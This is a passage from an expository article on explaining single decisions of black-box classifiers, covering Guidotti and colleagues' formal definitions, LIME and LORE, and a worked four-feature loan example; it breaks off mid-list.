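# The Black-Box Outcome Explanation Problem: What an Explanation of One Classifier Decision Must Provide

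## One decision from a classifier that cannot be read

The black-box outcome explanation problem in machine learning is to explain a single decision by a classifier, in terms a person can follow, when nobody can read the reasons off the classifier itself. For example, someone may want to know why a bank's software refused a loan or why a hospital's software marked a patient as high-risk. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) named the problem and stated it formally in *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models*. They wanted to bring some order to a literature in which nearly every paper used its own idea of an explanation.

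A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "grant" or "deny". The description consists of features, each with a value, such as 22 for "age" and "no" for "owns a car". A complete set of values is an instance, x, and the label that the classifier b returns for it is the decision, b(x). A classifier need not use machine learning, since Guidotti and colleagues also count rule systems that experts write by hand and any mixture of algorithms and human knowledge.

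### Two senses of "black box"

The survey defines a classifier as a black box if its internals are unknown to the observer, or if they are known but no human can interpret them. COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, is a black box in the first sense because its maker, Northpointe, keeps the model secret. As far as outsiders can tell, the model could be a short, readable list of rules. Disclosure would remove this first kind of opacity but not the second. A large neural network with published weights is still a black box, because anyone can see the weights but no one can interpret them.

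Many systems are opaque in both ways. *UNBOX* (2026) presents a method for studying image classifiers that outsiders can reach only through a programming interface. The interface returns probabilities, but the architecture, weights and training data stay hidden.

The term "black box" also describes explanation methods, which can cause confusion. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) distinguishes white-box methods, which need access to the model itself, from black-box methods, which need only its interface. Grad-CAM, a white-box method for image networks, uses the gradient for a class at the network's last convolutional layer to highlight the regions of the image that mattered. It works on a network that nobody can interpret, but not on one whose internals are secret. A method that needs only inputs and outputs works in both cases, and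 most of the methods that Guidotti and colleagues reviewed are of this kind.

Such a method needs query access, the ability to submit inputs of one's choice and see what the classifier returns. The extent of this access varies widely. An interface may return only a label or also a probability, and an investigator may be free to invent inputs or may hold only a fixed file of past decisions. The survey raises this last point but sets it aside for lack of literature. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, which introduced the explanation method LORE, the same group (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) assumes that one can query the black box as many times as necessary. They think this certainly holds in two settings, an argument in court and a company's stress test of a component of its own product.

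The company is a fair example. The court is a less obvious one, because someone must first make the bank open its system to queries. An applicant who has only a letter of refusal has no query access, so a bank employee, an expert or a regulator must query the system for them.

Hidden features are a further difficulty. In the survey's preprint, which has the same title, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) point out that a classifier may combine what a person typed into a form with data from other sources. Someone who varies the form's fields then controls only part of the input. Two identical forms can receive different decisions, and filling in more forms will not reveal why.

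### Four problems that the survey separates

Outcome explanation is one of four problems in the survey, all of which can arise when a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans. Model explanation seeks the logic of the whole classifier, for example by building a decision tree that imitates the network on every kind of application. Outcome explanation seeks the reason for one decision, such as why the network refused a particular applicant. Model inspection shows a particular property of the classifier, for instance through a curve of how the chance of approval changes with the applicant's age. Transparent box design does away with the black box, as when the bank trains a short list of rules on its past loans and uses those rules to decide.

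The boundaries between these problems are not entirely sharp. Guidotti and colleagues themselves place inspection somewhere between explaining a model and explaining an outcome, depending on the aim of the paper.

The second problem, explaining a single refusal, needs separate treatment because general accounts of a classifier, which would also explain each refusal, tend to be poor. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, observe that rule sets which imitate an entire black box are often either too crude to be accurate or too complicated to read. They expect the boundary between the two decisions to be simple, in all probability, around a single case, because a classifier with a tangled boundary around every training example has most likely memorised its data and would fail on new cases. That seems right, but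 it shows only that the boundary is simple around some cases, and the case a person asks about may not be one of them.

A good general explanation can also fail to explain an individual decision. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) describes a method that looks for a small set of features with a high score, where the score is the probability that the classifier gives the same label to a randomly drawn input and a second input drawn to agree with it on those features. The method only needs to query the classifier, so it suits a black box in either sense. But because the score is an average over the whole population of inputs, a set of features could score very well and still explain nothing about the decision on one unusual applicant.

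Transparent design raises a different question, which is whether anyone should have used a black box at all. A readable model sometimes performs worse. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports experiments in which the black box reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for a readable model fitted directly to the same outcomes. (AUC measures how well a model ranks cases; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.) Whether a gap of 0.017 justifies an unreadable classifier depends on how much harm the errors do and who suffers it. Whoever builds the system makes that choice. Pedreschi and colleagues treat explaining a box that others designed as the harder problem, because the investigator usually has neither the training data nor the internals and can only observe the box's behavior. The refused applicant is in that position or a worse one, and knowing that the bank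 could have used a simpler model does not explain the decision.

### Who asks, and what for

Some classifier decisions need no explanation. Guidotti and colleagues accept any black box when nothing important depends on the result, as when software sorts holiday photographs by whether they contain a cat.

When a decision has consequences, different people want explanations of it for different purposes. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the subjects of decisions, such as customers and patients; the operators who use a model's output in their work, such as doctors and bankers; the developers; and the validators, meaning auditors and compliance officers. It suggests that explanations of single decisions suit subjects and operators best, and that accounts of the whole model suit developers and validators. One person may hold more than one of these roles.

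The refused applicant wants to know why they were refused, or what could change the decision. *GFGE* (2026), a paper on bringing different explanation methods into one framework, lists both as questions an affected user asks. European data protection law gives applicants some support in this, though lawyers disagree about how far it goes. The survey cites a study of 500,000 credit records in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three large American credit bureaus. A person refused on the basis of one of those scores could reasonably wonder how much the decision depended on them and how much on which bureau supplied the score.

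A developer asks for an explanation in order to find faults. One well-known image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and its accuracy did not reveal this. A developer who asks why one photograph was labelled "wolf", and finds that the classifier relied on the snow, also learns something about every other photograph, so the division of labour that Dhar and colleagues propose can only be rough.

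A list of a system's input features is seldom enough for an auditor. In the 1970s and 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a computer program whose inputs did not include ethnicity. The program still discriminated against women and against ethnic minorities, whose ethnicity could be inferred from their surnames and places of birth. Guidotti and colleagues cite the case as a sign that automated discrimination is not new and need not come from a black box.

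The same document will not satisfy all of these people. Regulators and auditors expect a degree of formality that, according to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), may conflict with the simplicity end users want.

### From one type of model to any model

Early work mostly tried to explain whole models, and one type of model at a time. According to Guidotti and colleagues, the first program to imitate a neural network with a single decision tree was Trepan, which Craven and colleagues published in 1996. Trepan feeds inputs to the network and grows the tree from the labels it returns. Because the network can label any number of invented inputs, even the splits near the bottom of the tree are based on plenty of data. Other researchers extracted rules from neural networks, or summarised random forests, which classify by combining the votes of many decision trees. Some of these techniques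 relied on the model's internal structure. For example, a method that measures the distance between the trees of a forest cannot be applied to a neural network.

Trepan, on the other hand, does not use the classifier's internals. It was built for neural networks but would work on any classifier that can be queried, and Guidotti and colleagues observe that the same is true of several of its successors. So the step from model-specific to model-agnostic explanation came partly from noticing that existing methods could already be applied to other classifiers.

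Methods for explaining single outcomes developed later. For images and text, researchers produced saliency masks, which mark the part of a picture or sentence mainly responsible for the result. These usually depended on a particular type of network. LIME, from 2016, was designed to work with any classifier. It generates random variants of the case, gives more weight to the closer ones, and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs. The main table of the Pisa group's preprint lists 22 methods for explaining whole models and only seven for explaining outcomes. Five of the seven apply only to deep neural networks. The other two, LIME and a system by Turner and colleagues that gives explanations as logical rules, apply to any classifier.

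Some of these methods returned rules, some trees, and some a typical example, and the preprint ends with the complaint that there was no agreement on what an explanation is. The 2018 formalisation allowed for this disagreement by defining an explanation as a member of a set E of human-interpretable answers, where E depends on the method. Researchers still use this framework. For example, *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) defines a local explainer as a function from an instance and its predicted label to an explanation set E.

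### A loan classifier with four features

It is easier to compare what different methods return on a case small enough to check by hand. The classifier below is invented, modelled on an example in the LORE paper by Guidotti and colleagues. In their example, a 22-year-old with no job and no car is refused a loan of 10k. The loan would be granted if the applicant either were over 25 and asked for no more than 5k, or had a job as a clerk and owned a car.

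The invented classifier makes a complete rule out of those two routes. It has four features, each with the value yes or no:

- A: the applicant is over 25
- S: the amount is at most 5k
- J: the applicant has a job as a clerk
- C: the applicant owns a car

The classifier grants the loan if (A and S) or (J and C), and otherwise denies it. The applicant is the same young person as before, so all four values are "no" and the decision is "deny". Four yes/no features allow 16 inputs, and the table lists the decision for each.

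| | neither J nor C | J only | C only | J and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **neither A nor S** | deny (the applicant) | deny | deny | grant |
| **A only** | deny | deny | deny | grant |
| **S only** | deny | deny | deny | grant |
| **A and S** | grant | grant | grant | grant |

The bottom row and the right-hand column hold four grants each and share one cell, which makes 7 grants and 9 denials.

Unlike the reader, the explainer (the person or program that has to answer the applicant) cannot see the rule. It may submit any of the 16 combinations and receives "grant" or "deny", with no probability or other indication of how close the decision was. The four values alone determine the result.

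This case is easier than any real one because sixteen queries would reveal the entire table. With 30 yes/no features there would be more than a billion combinations, and with a feature such as exact income there would be too many to try. A realistic explainer can query only some combinations and must infer the rest, so success here is weak evidence for a method that depends on trying them all.

Even the full table of 16 answers would not show how the classifier reaches its decisions. Two if-statements could produce the same answers, and so could a neural network or a clerk with a list of the seven approved combinations. Queries show which decision each input leads to, so an explainer that relies on them alone cannot distinguish two mechanisms that agree on every input.

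The case also omits how common each combination is among applicants. Clerks with cars, for example, may be common or rare. Some methods need these frequencies to return an answer, and someone must then supply them from outside the classifier.

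## The formal definition and what it leaves open

The Pisa group formally defined the outcome explanation problem three times in 2018, and the differences between the definitions affect what counts as an answer.

### Three definitions from one year

The most detailed version is in the LORE paper, where Guidotti and colleagues spread it over three numbered definitions:

- Definition 3.1 states the problem. Given a black box b and an instance x, find an explanation e ∈ E, where E is a human-interpretable domain.
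- Definition 3.2 describes one way to solve it. Use some process ζ (zeta) to derive an interpretable predictor c = ζ(b, x), then obtain e = ε(c, x), where ε (epsilon) is an "explanation logic" that reasons over c and x.
- Definition 3.3 fixes the form of the answer. With y = c(x), a local explanation is a pair ⟨r, Φ⟩. Here r is a rule p → y whose conditions p are true of x, and Φ is a set of counterfactual rules that lead to the opposite decision. All of these rules must be consistent with c.

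The predictor c is the local surrogate, a readable model meant to imitate b around x. Most of the effort goes into ζ, which must choose inputs near x, submit them to b and fit c to the results. Extracting the explanation from c with ε is usually quick. If c is a decision tree, ε can follow the branch that x takes and return the conditions along it as the rule r.

A rule is consistent with c if it is part of c's decision logic, so that c returns y wherever the conditions p hold. A counterfactual rule changes some of the conditions in p and leads to the opposite decision. For example, replacing "age ≤ 25" with "age > 25" in {age ≤ 25, job = none} gives {age > 25, job = none}, which is a counterfactual rule if c returns the opposite decision when these conditions hold. For the young applicant, the paper gives the rule "aged 25 or under, no job, more than 5k → deny", with the two routes to a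 grant as counterfactual rules.

The survey's preprint built the surrogate from b and a dataset, without x, and required the surrogate to mimic b. The printed survey (Guidotti, 2018) is much closer to the LORE paper. It derives a local predictor from b and x, then derives an explanation from that predictor and x.

A surrogate built for x alone can be simpler because it has to describe only one region. In the LORE experiments on the COMPAS data, trees built for a single instance had an average depth of 4.7, while one tree built from all the test instances had a depth of 12.

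Two other changes in the printed version matter more for the definition. First, the surrogate c is no longer required to mimic b. The survey still includes fidelity, the share of test instances on which c and b agree, but only as a score for evaluating c. Second, the surrogate is now part of the problem definition. Definition 3.1 in the LORE paper leaves open how one finds e, whereas the printed survey requires an explanation found "through an interpretable local predictor". Read strictly, this wording excludes any method that explains a decision without building a second model.

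The definition as printed is also slightly circular. Guidotti describes an interpretable predictor as one for which a global or local explanation is available, and then defines an explanation as something derived from an interpretable predictor. This does little harm in familiar cases, because the survey lists examples such as decision trees and rule-based classifiers. But it means the definition cannot settle whether a new kind of model counts as interpretable or a new kind of answer counts as an explanation.

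### What the definitions let through

Suppose E is the set of all if-then rules about the four loan features. "If the applicant owns a car, deny" belongs to E, although it does not apply to the applicant. "If the amount is over 5k, grant" also belongs to E, although it gets the decision wrong. Taken literally, Definition 3.1 requires only that an explanation belong to E, so both rules satisfy it, and a program that printed the same rule for every applicant at every bank would solve the problem.

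The definition can fairly be read as excluding false rules, since a false rule does not explain anything, but that reading relies on the word "explanation", which the definition leaves undefined. The authors evidently intend c to be accurate, since they write that it should accurately reproduce the local behavior of the black box, and their experiments measure whether it does. In the definitions, though, accuracy depends entirely on the choice of ζ, which can be any process.

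Definitions 3.2 and 3.3 add structure without closing this gap. Suppose that ζ returns a surrogate that looks only at whether the applicant owns a car, and grants the loan if so. The explanation is then:

- rule: no car → deny
- counterfactual rule: car → grant

This meets every condition in Definition 3.3. The rule is true of the applicant, both rules are consistent with c, and the counterfactual changes only one condition. The surrogate also gives the applicant the same decision as the real classifier, and the two agree on 11 of the 16 possible inputs. But if the applicant buys a car and applies again, the bank will still refuse, even though the surrogate would approve the application. Under the bank's classifier, a car helps only someone who also works as a clerk.

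The surrogate may not reproduce the decision it is meant to explain. Definition 3.3 sets y = c(x) but does not require c(x) to equal b(x). If the bank refused a loan and the surrogate predicts approval, a rule explaining the approval satisfies the definition. Guidotti and colleagues measure how often the two decisions match on the explained instance, which they call the hit rate. For LORE it averaged 0.942 on the COMPAS data and 0.925 on a set of German credit records, so the two decisions differed in roughly six to eight percent of cases.

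*Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making*, a later paper on LORE by Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, describes the rule as giving the reason for y = b(x). But its construction of the rule still sets y = c(x) and checks consistency only with the surrogate c. The two descriptions agree whenever c(x) = b(x). Since b(x) is already known, a program can detect a mismatch without any extra queries, and it could then discard the surrogate and build another.

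Accuracy alone would not be enough either. The rule "not over 25, more than 5k, not a clerk, no car → deny" is true of both the applicant and the bank's classifier, because only one of the 16 inputs satisfies it and the classifier denies that input. But the rule merely repeats the form and the decision. Guidotti and colleagues expect counterfactual rules to be minimal, meaning that they change as few conditions as possible, but they mention this outside Definition 3.3 and do not expect anything similar of the rule r.

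The phrase "human-interpretable domain" has a related weakness, because it describes the set E rather than the particular explanation someone receives. If-then rules are generally easy to read, but a rule with 200 conditions is not. Guidotti accepts this in the survey's discussion of explanations, where an explanation that captures the black box perfectly can still fail because of its size alone. Readers also differ in what they can understand, but the 2018 definitions don't mention the reader. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) suggest that machine learning practitioners may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic dependencies), while laypeople may be more comfortable with a few weighted features.

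### What one would have to add

Some of the missing conditions concern the classifier. For a rule p → y and its counterfactuals, one could require that:

- y = b(x), so that the rule is about the decision actually made
- b itself returns y on at least a stated share of the inputs that satisfy p, within a stated neighbourhood of x
- b itself returns the opposite decision when someone makes the changes that a counterfactual recommends

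Whether a rule meets the neighbourhood requirement depends on which neighbourhood is chosen, and the definitions don't specify how to choose it. For example, five inputs differ from the applicant's in at most one feature. Four of them have no car, and the classifier denies all four, so the rule "no car → deny" is 100% accurate in that neighbourhood. Among all 16 inputs, eight have no car and the classifier denies six of those, so the rule is 75% accurate overall.

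The requirement on counterfactuals is much easier to check. Querying the classifier once, with a car added to the applicant's form, would have shown that the advice was bad.

Other conditions concern the recipient. The explanation must be short enough to read and tell them something they did not already know. It may also have to be usable, and in some settings it must satisfy the law. Later sections discuss each condition, because none is as simple as it sounds.

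The LIME paper, two years older than the definitions, already had some of this in its central formula. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of x as

ξ(x) = argmin over g ∈ G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier's output, G is a family of readable models such as linear ones, and g is a candidate from that family. The weight π_x measures how close other inputs are to x, L measures how badly g imitates f on inputs near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The chosen explanation is the candidate with the lowest sum of L and Ω. Unlike in Definition 3.1, both the classifier and the neighbourhood therefore help determine which explanation is right.

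But the formula only selects the best candidate in G, which may still be bad. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier is highly non-linear even near x, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They propose estimating how faithful the chosen model is and showing the user that estimate. This is sensible, but the user must still decide how much unfaithfulness to accept.

### Which methods build a surrogate

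Definition 3.2 works well for comparing methods, whatever its faults as a test of their answers. The table applies it to six methods. In the access column, "free queries" means that the method can submit any inputs.

| Method | Access | ζ: how it builds the surrogate | c: the surrogate | ε: how it reads off the answer | E: the possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | free queries, scores or labels | random variants of x, weighted by closeness | linear model with few features | lists the weights | feature weights |
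| SHAP | outputs for combinations of features | none needed | none | none; averages each feature's effect on the output | one number per feature |
| Anchors | free queries, labels | none needed; searches for a rule | none, or the rule itself | none | one rule |
| LORE | free queries, labels, facts about the features | a genetic algorithm breeds neighbours of x | decision tree | follows branches of the tree | a rule and counterfactual rules |
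| Counterfactual search | free queries, labels or scores | none needed; searches for an altered instance | none | none | an altered instance |
| ABELE | free queries, labels, sample images | neighbours generated in a compressed code for images | decision tree on that code | turns codes that satisfy the tree's rules back into images | similar images with the same or another label, and a saliency map |

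LIME, LORE and ABELE follow the route in Definition 3.2, though LIME and ABELE do not fit it exactly. LIME's linear model takes as input the presence or absence of readable components, such as words or image patches, which need not be the features the classifier uses. So c applies to a simplified version of x rather than to x itself. The linear model also outputs a number rather than a decision, so one has to choose a cut-off before checking whether c(x) equals b(x).

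ABELE's surrogate c is a decision tree, which the survey counts as interpretable. But the tree's conditions refer to the compressed code, and a person can't interpret a condition such as "the seventh number in the code is below 0.3". The answer becomes readable only when ε produces images. In this case, c is therefore interpretable only in a loose sense, and ε must do much more than in LORE.

The other three methods do not need a surrogate. SHAP bases its scores on the Shapley value, a game theory concept that *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes as a feature's marginal contribution across all possible combinations of features. That definition refers to the classifier's outputs, not a surrogate's, even if a program takes shortcuts to compute the scores. Counterfactual search, as Guidotti and colleagues describe it, solves an optimization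 problem to find an instance close to x that the black box itself classifies differently.

Anchors is a borderline case. Pedreschi and colleagues group it with the methods that build an interpretable classifier around x, and it fits Definition 3.2 if we call the rule it returns the surrogate c. Then ε only returns c. But nearly any answer could be called its own surrogate in the same way, so fitting the definition like this shows very little about a method.

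Methods that skip the surrogate have the advantage of testing their explanations against the black box, b. An anchor must reach a set level of precision, meaning that b returns the same decision on a large enough share of the sampled inputs that satisfy the rule. An altered instance counts as a counterfactual only if b reverses its decision. LORE and LIME can make the same checks afterwards, but nothing in the 2018 definitions, including Definition 3.3, requires them to.

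Definition 3.3 requires an explanation to be a pair of a rule and counterfactual rules. This excludes most of the entries in the table, such as lists of weights, altered instances and sets of images. Definition 3.3 is best read as a description of LORE's own output, and Definition 3.1 as the definition meant to apply generally.

### How later papers used the framing

*Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020), which introduced ABELE, repeats Definition 3.1 almost word for word for image classifiers, but returns images instead of the pair of rules as the final answer. The same definition works for both loan forms and photographs because it requires so little of E.

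*RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 paper from Pisa on software that supports doctors, keeps even less of the definition. Its local explainer, φ: (X, Ỹ) → E, takes only the instance and its predicted label, omitting both the surrogate and the classifier b. Taken literally, this means the explanation must be the same for any two classifiers that give a patient the same label. That cannot be right, because a bank that refuses everyone and the bank in the loan example both refuse the young applicant, but only at the second bank could the applicant do anything about it. Presumably φ is meant to be built for one particular classifier, which the notation leaves implicit. The paper's experiments use LIME, which has to query the classifier.

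The same system passes the explanation to a language model, which rewrites it for the doctor using retrieved medical texts. The language model can also make its own prediction and explain it. In the simplest design, the software shows this second explanation only when the language model's prediction matches the classifier's. This resembles the condition c(x) = b(x) and has the same limit, because a language model and a classifier can both predict diabetes for different reasons.

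### What kind of access the definition assumes

The notation ζ(b, x) implies that one can call b at will. The survey leaves out two limits on this access, fixed records and hidden features. These limits, and whether b returns labels or scores, determine which methods in the table can be used.

An explanation method that can query the black box without restriction may make a great many queries. The LORE experiments used a population of 1,000 neighbours evolving over ten generations, which could require up to 10,000 queries to explain one decision. That is trivial for a company testing its own model, but it could be prohibitive for an outsider whose access is slow, limited or paid.

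If we have only a file of past decisions D, we must build the surrogate from D and x, and we cannot fill the gaps in D. Suppose the file covers ten of the 16 possible loan applications. Each of the other six could be a grant or a denial, so 2⁶ = 64 different classifiers fit the file perfectly. If the file contains no clerk with a car, we cannot learn from it that this combination would reverse the decision.

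A fixed file can still provide a neighbourhood for x if it includes the decisions. Guidotti and colleagues used the 100 test instances closest to x as the neighbourhood in one of their baselines for LORE. For people who have only their own letter of refusal, Pedreschi and colleagues suggest "watchdog platforms", on which users would pool their decision records under privacy protection. This would give outsiders a file, but only of people who chose to contribute.

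LORE also needs some knowledge of the features that ζ(b, x) does not show. The explainer is assumed to know the permitted range of each feature and possibly how common its values are. When the genetic algorithm changes a value at random, it draws the new one from the distribution of that feature's values, which in the experiments came from the test instances. The black box and the instance therefore do not fully determine the explanation. Two explainers with the same b and x but different background data could produce different surrogates, and so could one explainer who runs the program twice, since both LORE and LIME generate inputs at random.

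A hidden feature causes more trouble. Suppose the bank's decision is really b(x, u), where u is something the bank looks up, such as a payment history. If u stays fixed while the explainer varies the form, the results are reliable, but only for people with the same u. If u changes from one query to the next, a surrogate fitted to the answers will attribute some of u's effects to the visible features.

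Sometimes an explainer has access to every input but still lacks the feature that matters to people. In 2016 Amazon used software to choose areas for free same-day delivery, and the selection excluded minority neighbourhoods. An explanation based on the system's inputs might be "postcode c → no free delivery". Pedreschi and colleagues propose combining such rules with public data, such as "postcode c → minority neighbourhood", to derive a rule linking minority neighbourhoods to the lack of free delivery. Without the public data, an auditor would miss this link even if the postcode rule were perfectly accurate.

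Varying the loan application shows the difference between labels and scores. Changing any single feature of the young applicant's form leaves the decision at "deny". An explainer who sees only labels and tries only these four changes will conclude that no feature matters. If the bank's system also returned a probability of approval, some of the changes might raise it from, say, 5% to 20%, which would give the explainer a reason to explore those changes further.

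But a score also changes what is being explained. LIME accepts either a probability or a yes/no label. When it receives a probability, its weights describe what raises or lowers that probability, whereas Definition 3.1 is about the decision b(x). A feature that raises the applicant's chance of approval from 5% to 20% would get a substantial weight, although changing it would still leave the applicant without a loan.

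## Building a local surrogate around the case

LIME and LORE differ in how they choose inputs near x and in which simple model they fit to the classifier's outputs. For the loan classifier, these choices determine whether the applicant learns anything useful.

### How LIME works

LIME works on the readable parts of a case, such as words or image patches. The procedure of Ribeiro and colleagues has four steps:

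1. Perturb. Pick at random how many parts to keep and which ones, and remove the rest. The result is a variant z, such as an email with some words missing or a photograph with some patches greyed out. A string of ones and zeros, z′, records which parts remain.
2. Query. Submit z to the classifier and record the output f(z), writing a yes/no label as 1 or 0.
3. Weight. Give z the weight π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls. An exact copy of x has weight 1, and a variant at distance 2σ has a weight of about 0.02.
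4. Fit. Find the linear model g(z′) = w · z′ that best predicts the recorded outputs, using no more than K parts.

The fourth step gives specific content to the loss L and the complexity term Ω in LIME's general formula. The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over all the variants:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

The complexity term is zero if g uses at most K parts and infinite otherwise, which limits the explanation to K parts. Finding the best model under this limit is intractable, so LIME approximates it. It selects K parts with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fits their weights by ordinary least squares. The user sees the K parts and their weights.

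The time needed to build a surrogate depends mainly on how quickly the classifier makes predictions. Using 5,000 variants, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a decision by a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. For a large image network, each explanation took around ten minutes.

An example from the LIME paper shows the method at its best. A classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME's explanation of one message gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer can see from this explanation that something is wrong with the classifier, even if the weights are imprecise.

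Removing parts of an input doesn't always reveal why the model chose a label, though. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". No single patch is responsible for that label, so a list of patches can't explain it.

### A linear surrogate for the loan classifier

In the loan case, the parts are the applicant's four "no" answers, and perturbing the form means changing some of them to "yes". There are only 16 variants, so we can query them all instead of sampling. Score a grant as 1 and a denial as 0, and give every variant the same weight. The best linear fit is then:

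score = −5/16 + 3/8 × (number of answers changed)

The classifier grants five of the eight applications from people over 25 and two of the eight from younger people, which gives the difference of 3/8. The difference is the same for each of the other three features. The average score is 7/16 and the average number of changes is two, so the intercept is 7/16 − 2 × 3/8 = −5/16.

We can turn the score into a decision by having the surrogate grant the loan when the score is above 0.5. Two changes give a score of 7/16, so the surrogate denies the loan, and three give 13/16, so it grants it. The surrogate agrees with the classifier on 14 of the 16 inputs. It is wrong about the applicant over 25 who asks for a small loan and about the clerk who owns a car. These two pairs of changes are the smallest that reverse the classifier's decision. An applicant who relied on the surrogate would think that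 all four changes help equally and that getting the loan takes three of them, in any combination, when either pair would be enough.

Other weights would not fully solve the problem. AS denotes the application that changes only A and S, and the other pairs are named the same way. In any linear model, the scores of AS and JC add up to the same total as the scores of AJ and SC, because both totals contain each weight once. But the classifier grants AS and JC and denies AJ and SC. To match it, a linear surrogate would have to score AS and JC above the cut-off and AJ and SC at or below it, which would make the first total larger. So every linear surrogate gets at least one input wrong. The best possible score is 15 out of 16, for example with weights of 1 for A and S, weights of 2 for J and C, and a grant when the total is above 3. That surrogate correctly grants the application that changes only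 the job and the car, but wrongly denies AS.

A smaller neighbourhood doesn't help either. The table shows the best linear fit when we include only variants with up to a given number of changes.

| Changes allowed | Inputs | Grants among them | Intercept | Added per change | Agreement at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 of 5 |
| at most 2 | 11 | 2 | −2/13 | 3/13 | 9 of 11 |
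| at most 3 | 15 | 6 | −4/11 | 9/22 | 13 of 15 |
| any number | 16 | 7 | −5/16 | 3/8 | 14 of 16 |

The classifier grants no application within one change of the case, so a surrogate that always predicts "deny", with a weight of zero for every feature, is perfectly accurate there but gives the applicant no information. In each of the wider neighbourhoods, the weights are no longer zero, but the surrogate gets the same two inputs wrong.

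LIME's kernel width σ controls the same trade-off gradually. A small σ puts nearly all the weight on the first five inputs, and increasing it brings the weights closer to equal. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, point out that LIME's default width, ¾√n for n features, is too large to be truly local. With the four loan features, the default is 1.5, so if D is the straight-line distance, an application that differs from the applicant's in every answer still gets a weight of 0.17.

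### What the weights mean

Even when the classifier is linear, LIME's weights need not match the classifier's. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, consider a black box f(x) = w · x with numerical features. If removing a feature means setting it to zero, then removing feature i lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, so LIME recovers that product rather than wᵢ. Suppose a bank's score adds 0.001 per euro of monthly income and an applicant earns 800 euros. LIME then gives income a weight of 0.8. For an applicant with no income, it would give income a weight of zero, although the bank applies the same formula to both applicants.

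Han and colleagues confirmed this on a linear model of life expectancy, fitted to World Health Organization data with 20 features. For 100 test cases, LIME's weights matched the model's weights multiplied by the inputs. Han and colleagues consider this a fault because they think an explanation should recover the black box whenever the black box is simple enough. Whether it is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. Multiplying the weight by the input gives a reasonable answer to "how much did my income add to my score?", but a poor one to "what would another 100 euros do?"

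Another problem is that on/off perturbation tests each numerical feature at only two values, its own and zero. Han and colleagues construct a function from sine waves that returns the same output at both values but varies in between. LIME would give these features no weight. The same would happen without sine waves, for any feature that affects the output only at intermediate values.

### How LORE searches for neighbours

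LORE deals with the empty neighbourhood in the first row of the table by looking deliberately for inputs on both sides of the decision. Guidotti and colleagues run a genetic algorithm twice, once for neighbours that receive the same decision as x and once for neighbours that receive the opposite one. Each search maximises its own fitness function:

- same decision: I(b(z) = b(x)) + (1 − d(x, z)) − I(z = x)
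- opposite decision: I(b(z) ≠ b(x)) + (1 − d(x, z)) − I(z = x)

I(...) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The distance d runs from 0 to 1. LORE calculates it by averaging the share of categorical features that differ and the normalised Euclidean distance between numerical features, weighted by the number of features of each kind. The first term rewards the desired decision and the second rewards closeness to x. The last term penalises exact copies of x, which would otherwise score highest in the same-decision search.

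Each search starts with a population of 500 copies of x and runs for ten generations. In every generation, the algorithm:

- selects the fittest members
- crosses some of them, with probability 0.5, by swapping the values of two features between two parents
- mutates some of the results, with probability 0.2, by replacing values at random
- queries the black box and scores the new population.

For example, suppose one input is a 25-year-old clerk who earns 800 and owns a car, and another is a 30-year-old employer who earns 2,000 and has no car. Crossing them could produce a 25-year-old employer who earns 2,000 and owns a car. The two final populations together form a balanced neighbourhood of 1,000 inputs. The later paper on LORE raises the crossover probability to 0.7 and keeps the other settings the same.

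All four loan features are categorical, so each change adds 1/4 to the distance. The fitness values are:

| Altered application | Decision | Fitness, same decision | Fitness, opposite decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no change | deny | 1 | 0 |
| one change | deny | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| two changes, wrong pair | deny | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| two changes, AS or JC | grant | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| three changes | grant | 0.25 | 1.25 |
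| four changes | grant | 0 | 1 |

The best same-decision neighbours are the four applications with one change. The best opposite-decision neighbours are AS and JC, the two inputs the linear surrogate got wrong. A crossover between an applicant with only A changed and one with only S changed can produce AS in one step.

The opposite-decision search would be harder if reversing the decision took many changes at once. Until a variant reverses the decision, its fitness only falls as it moves away from x. Fitness doesn't measure how close a variant is to a grant, so the search has to find the right combination largely by luck.

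### Reading the answer off the tree

LORE labels the neighbourhood with the black box's decisions and fits a decision tree to it. Guidotti and colleagues illustrate the next step with a 22-year-old clerk who earns 800 and is refused a loan. The tree sends this applicant down a path with the conditions "age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income ≤ 900", so the rule is that these conditions lead to "deny". Four other paths lead to "grant":

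- age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income > 900
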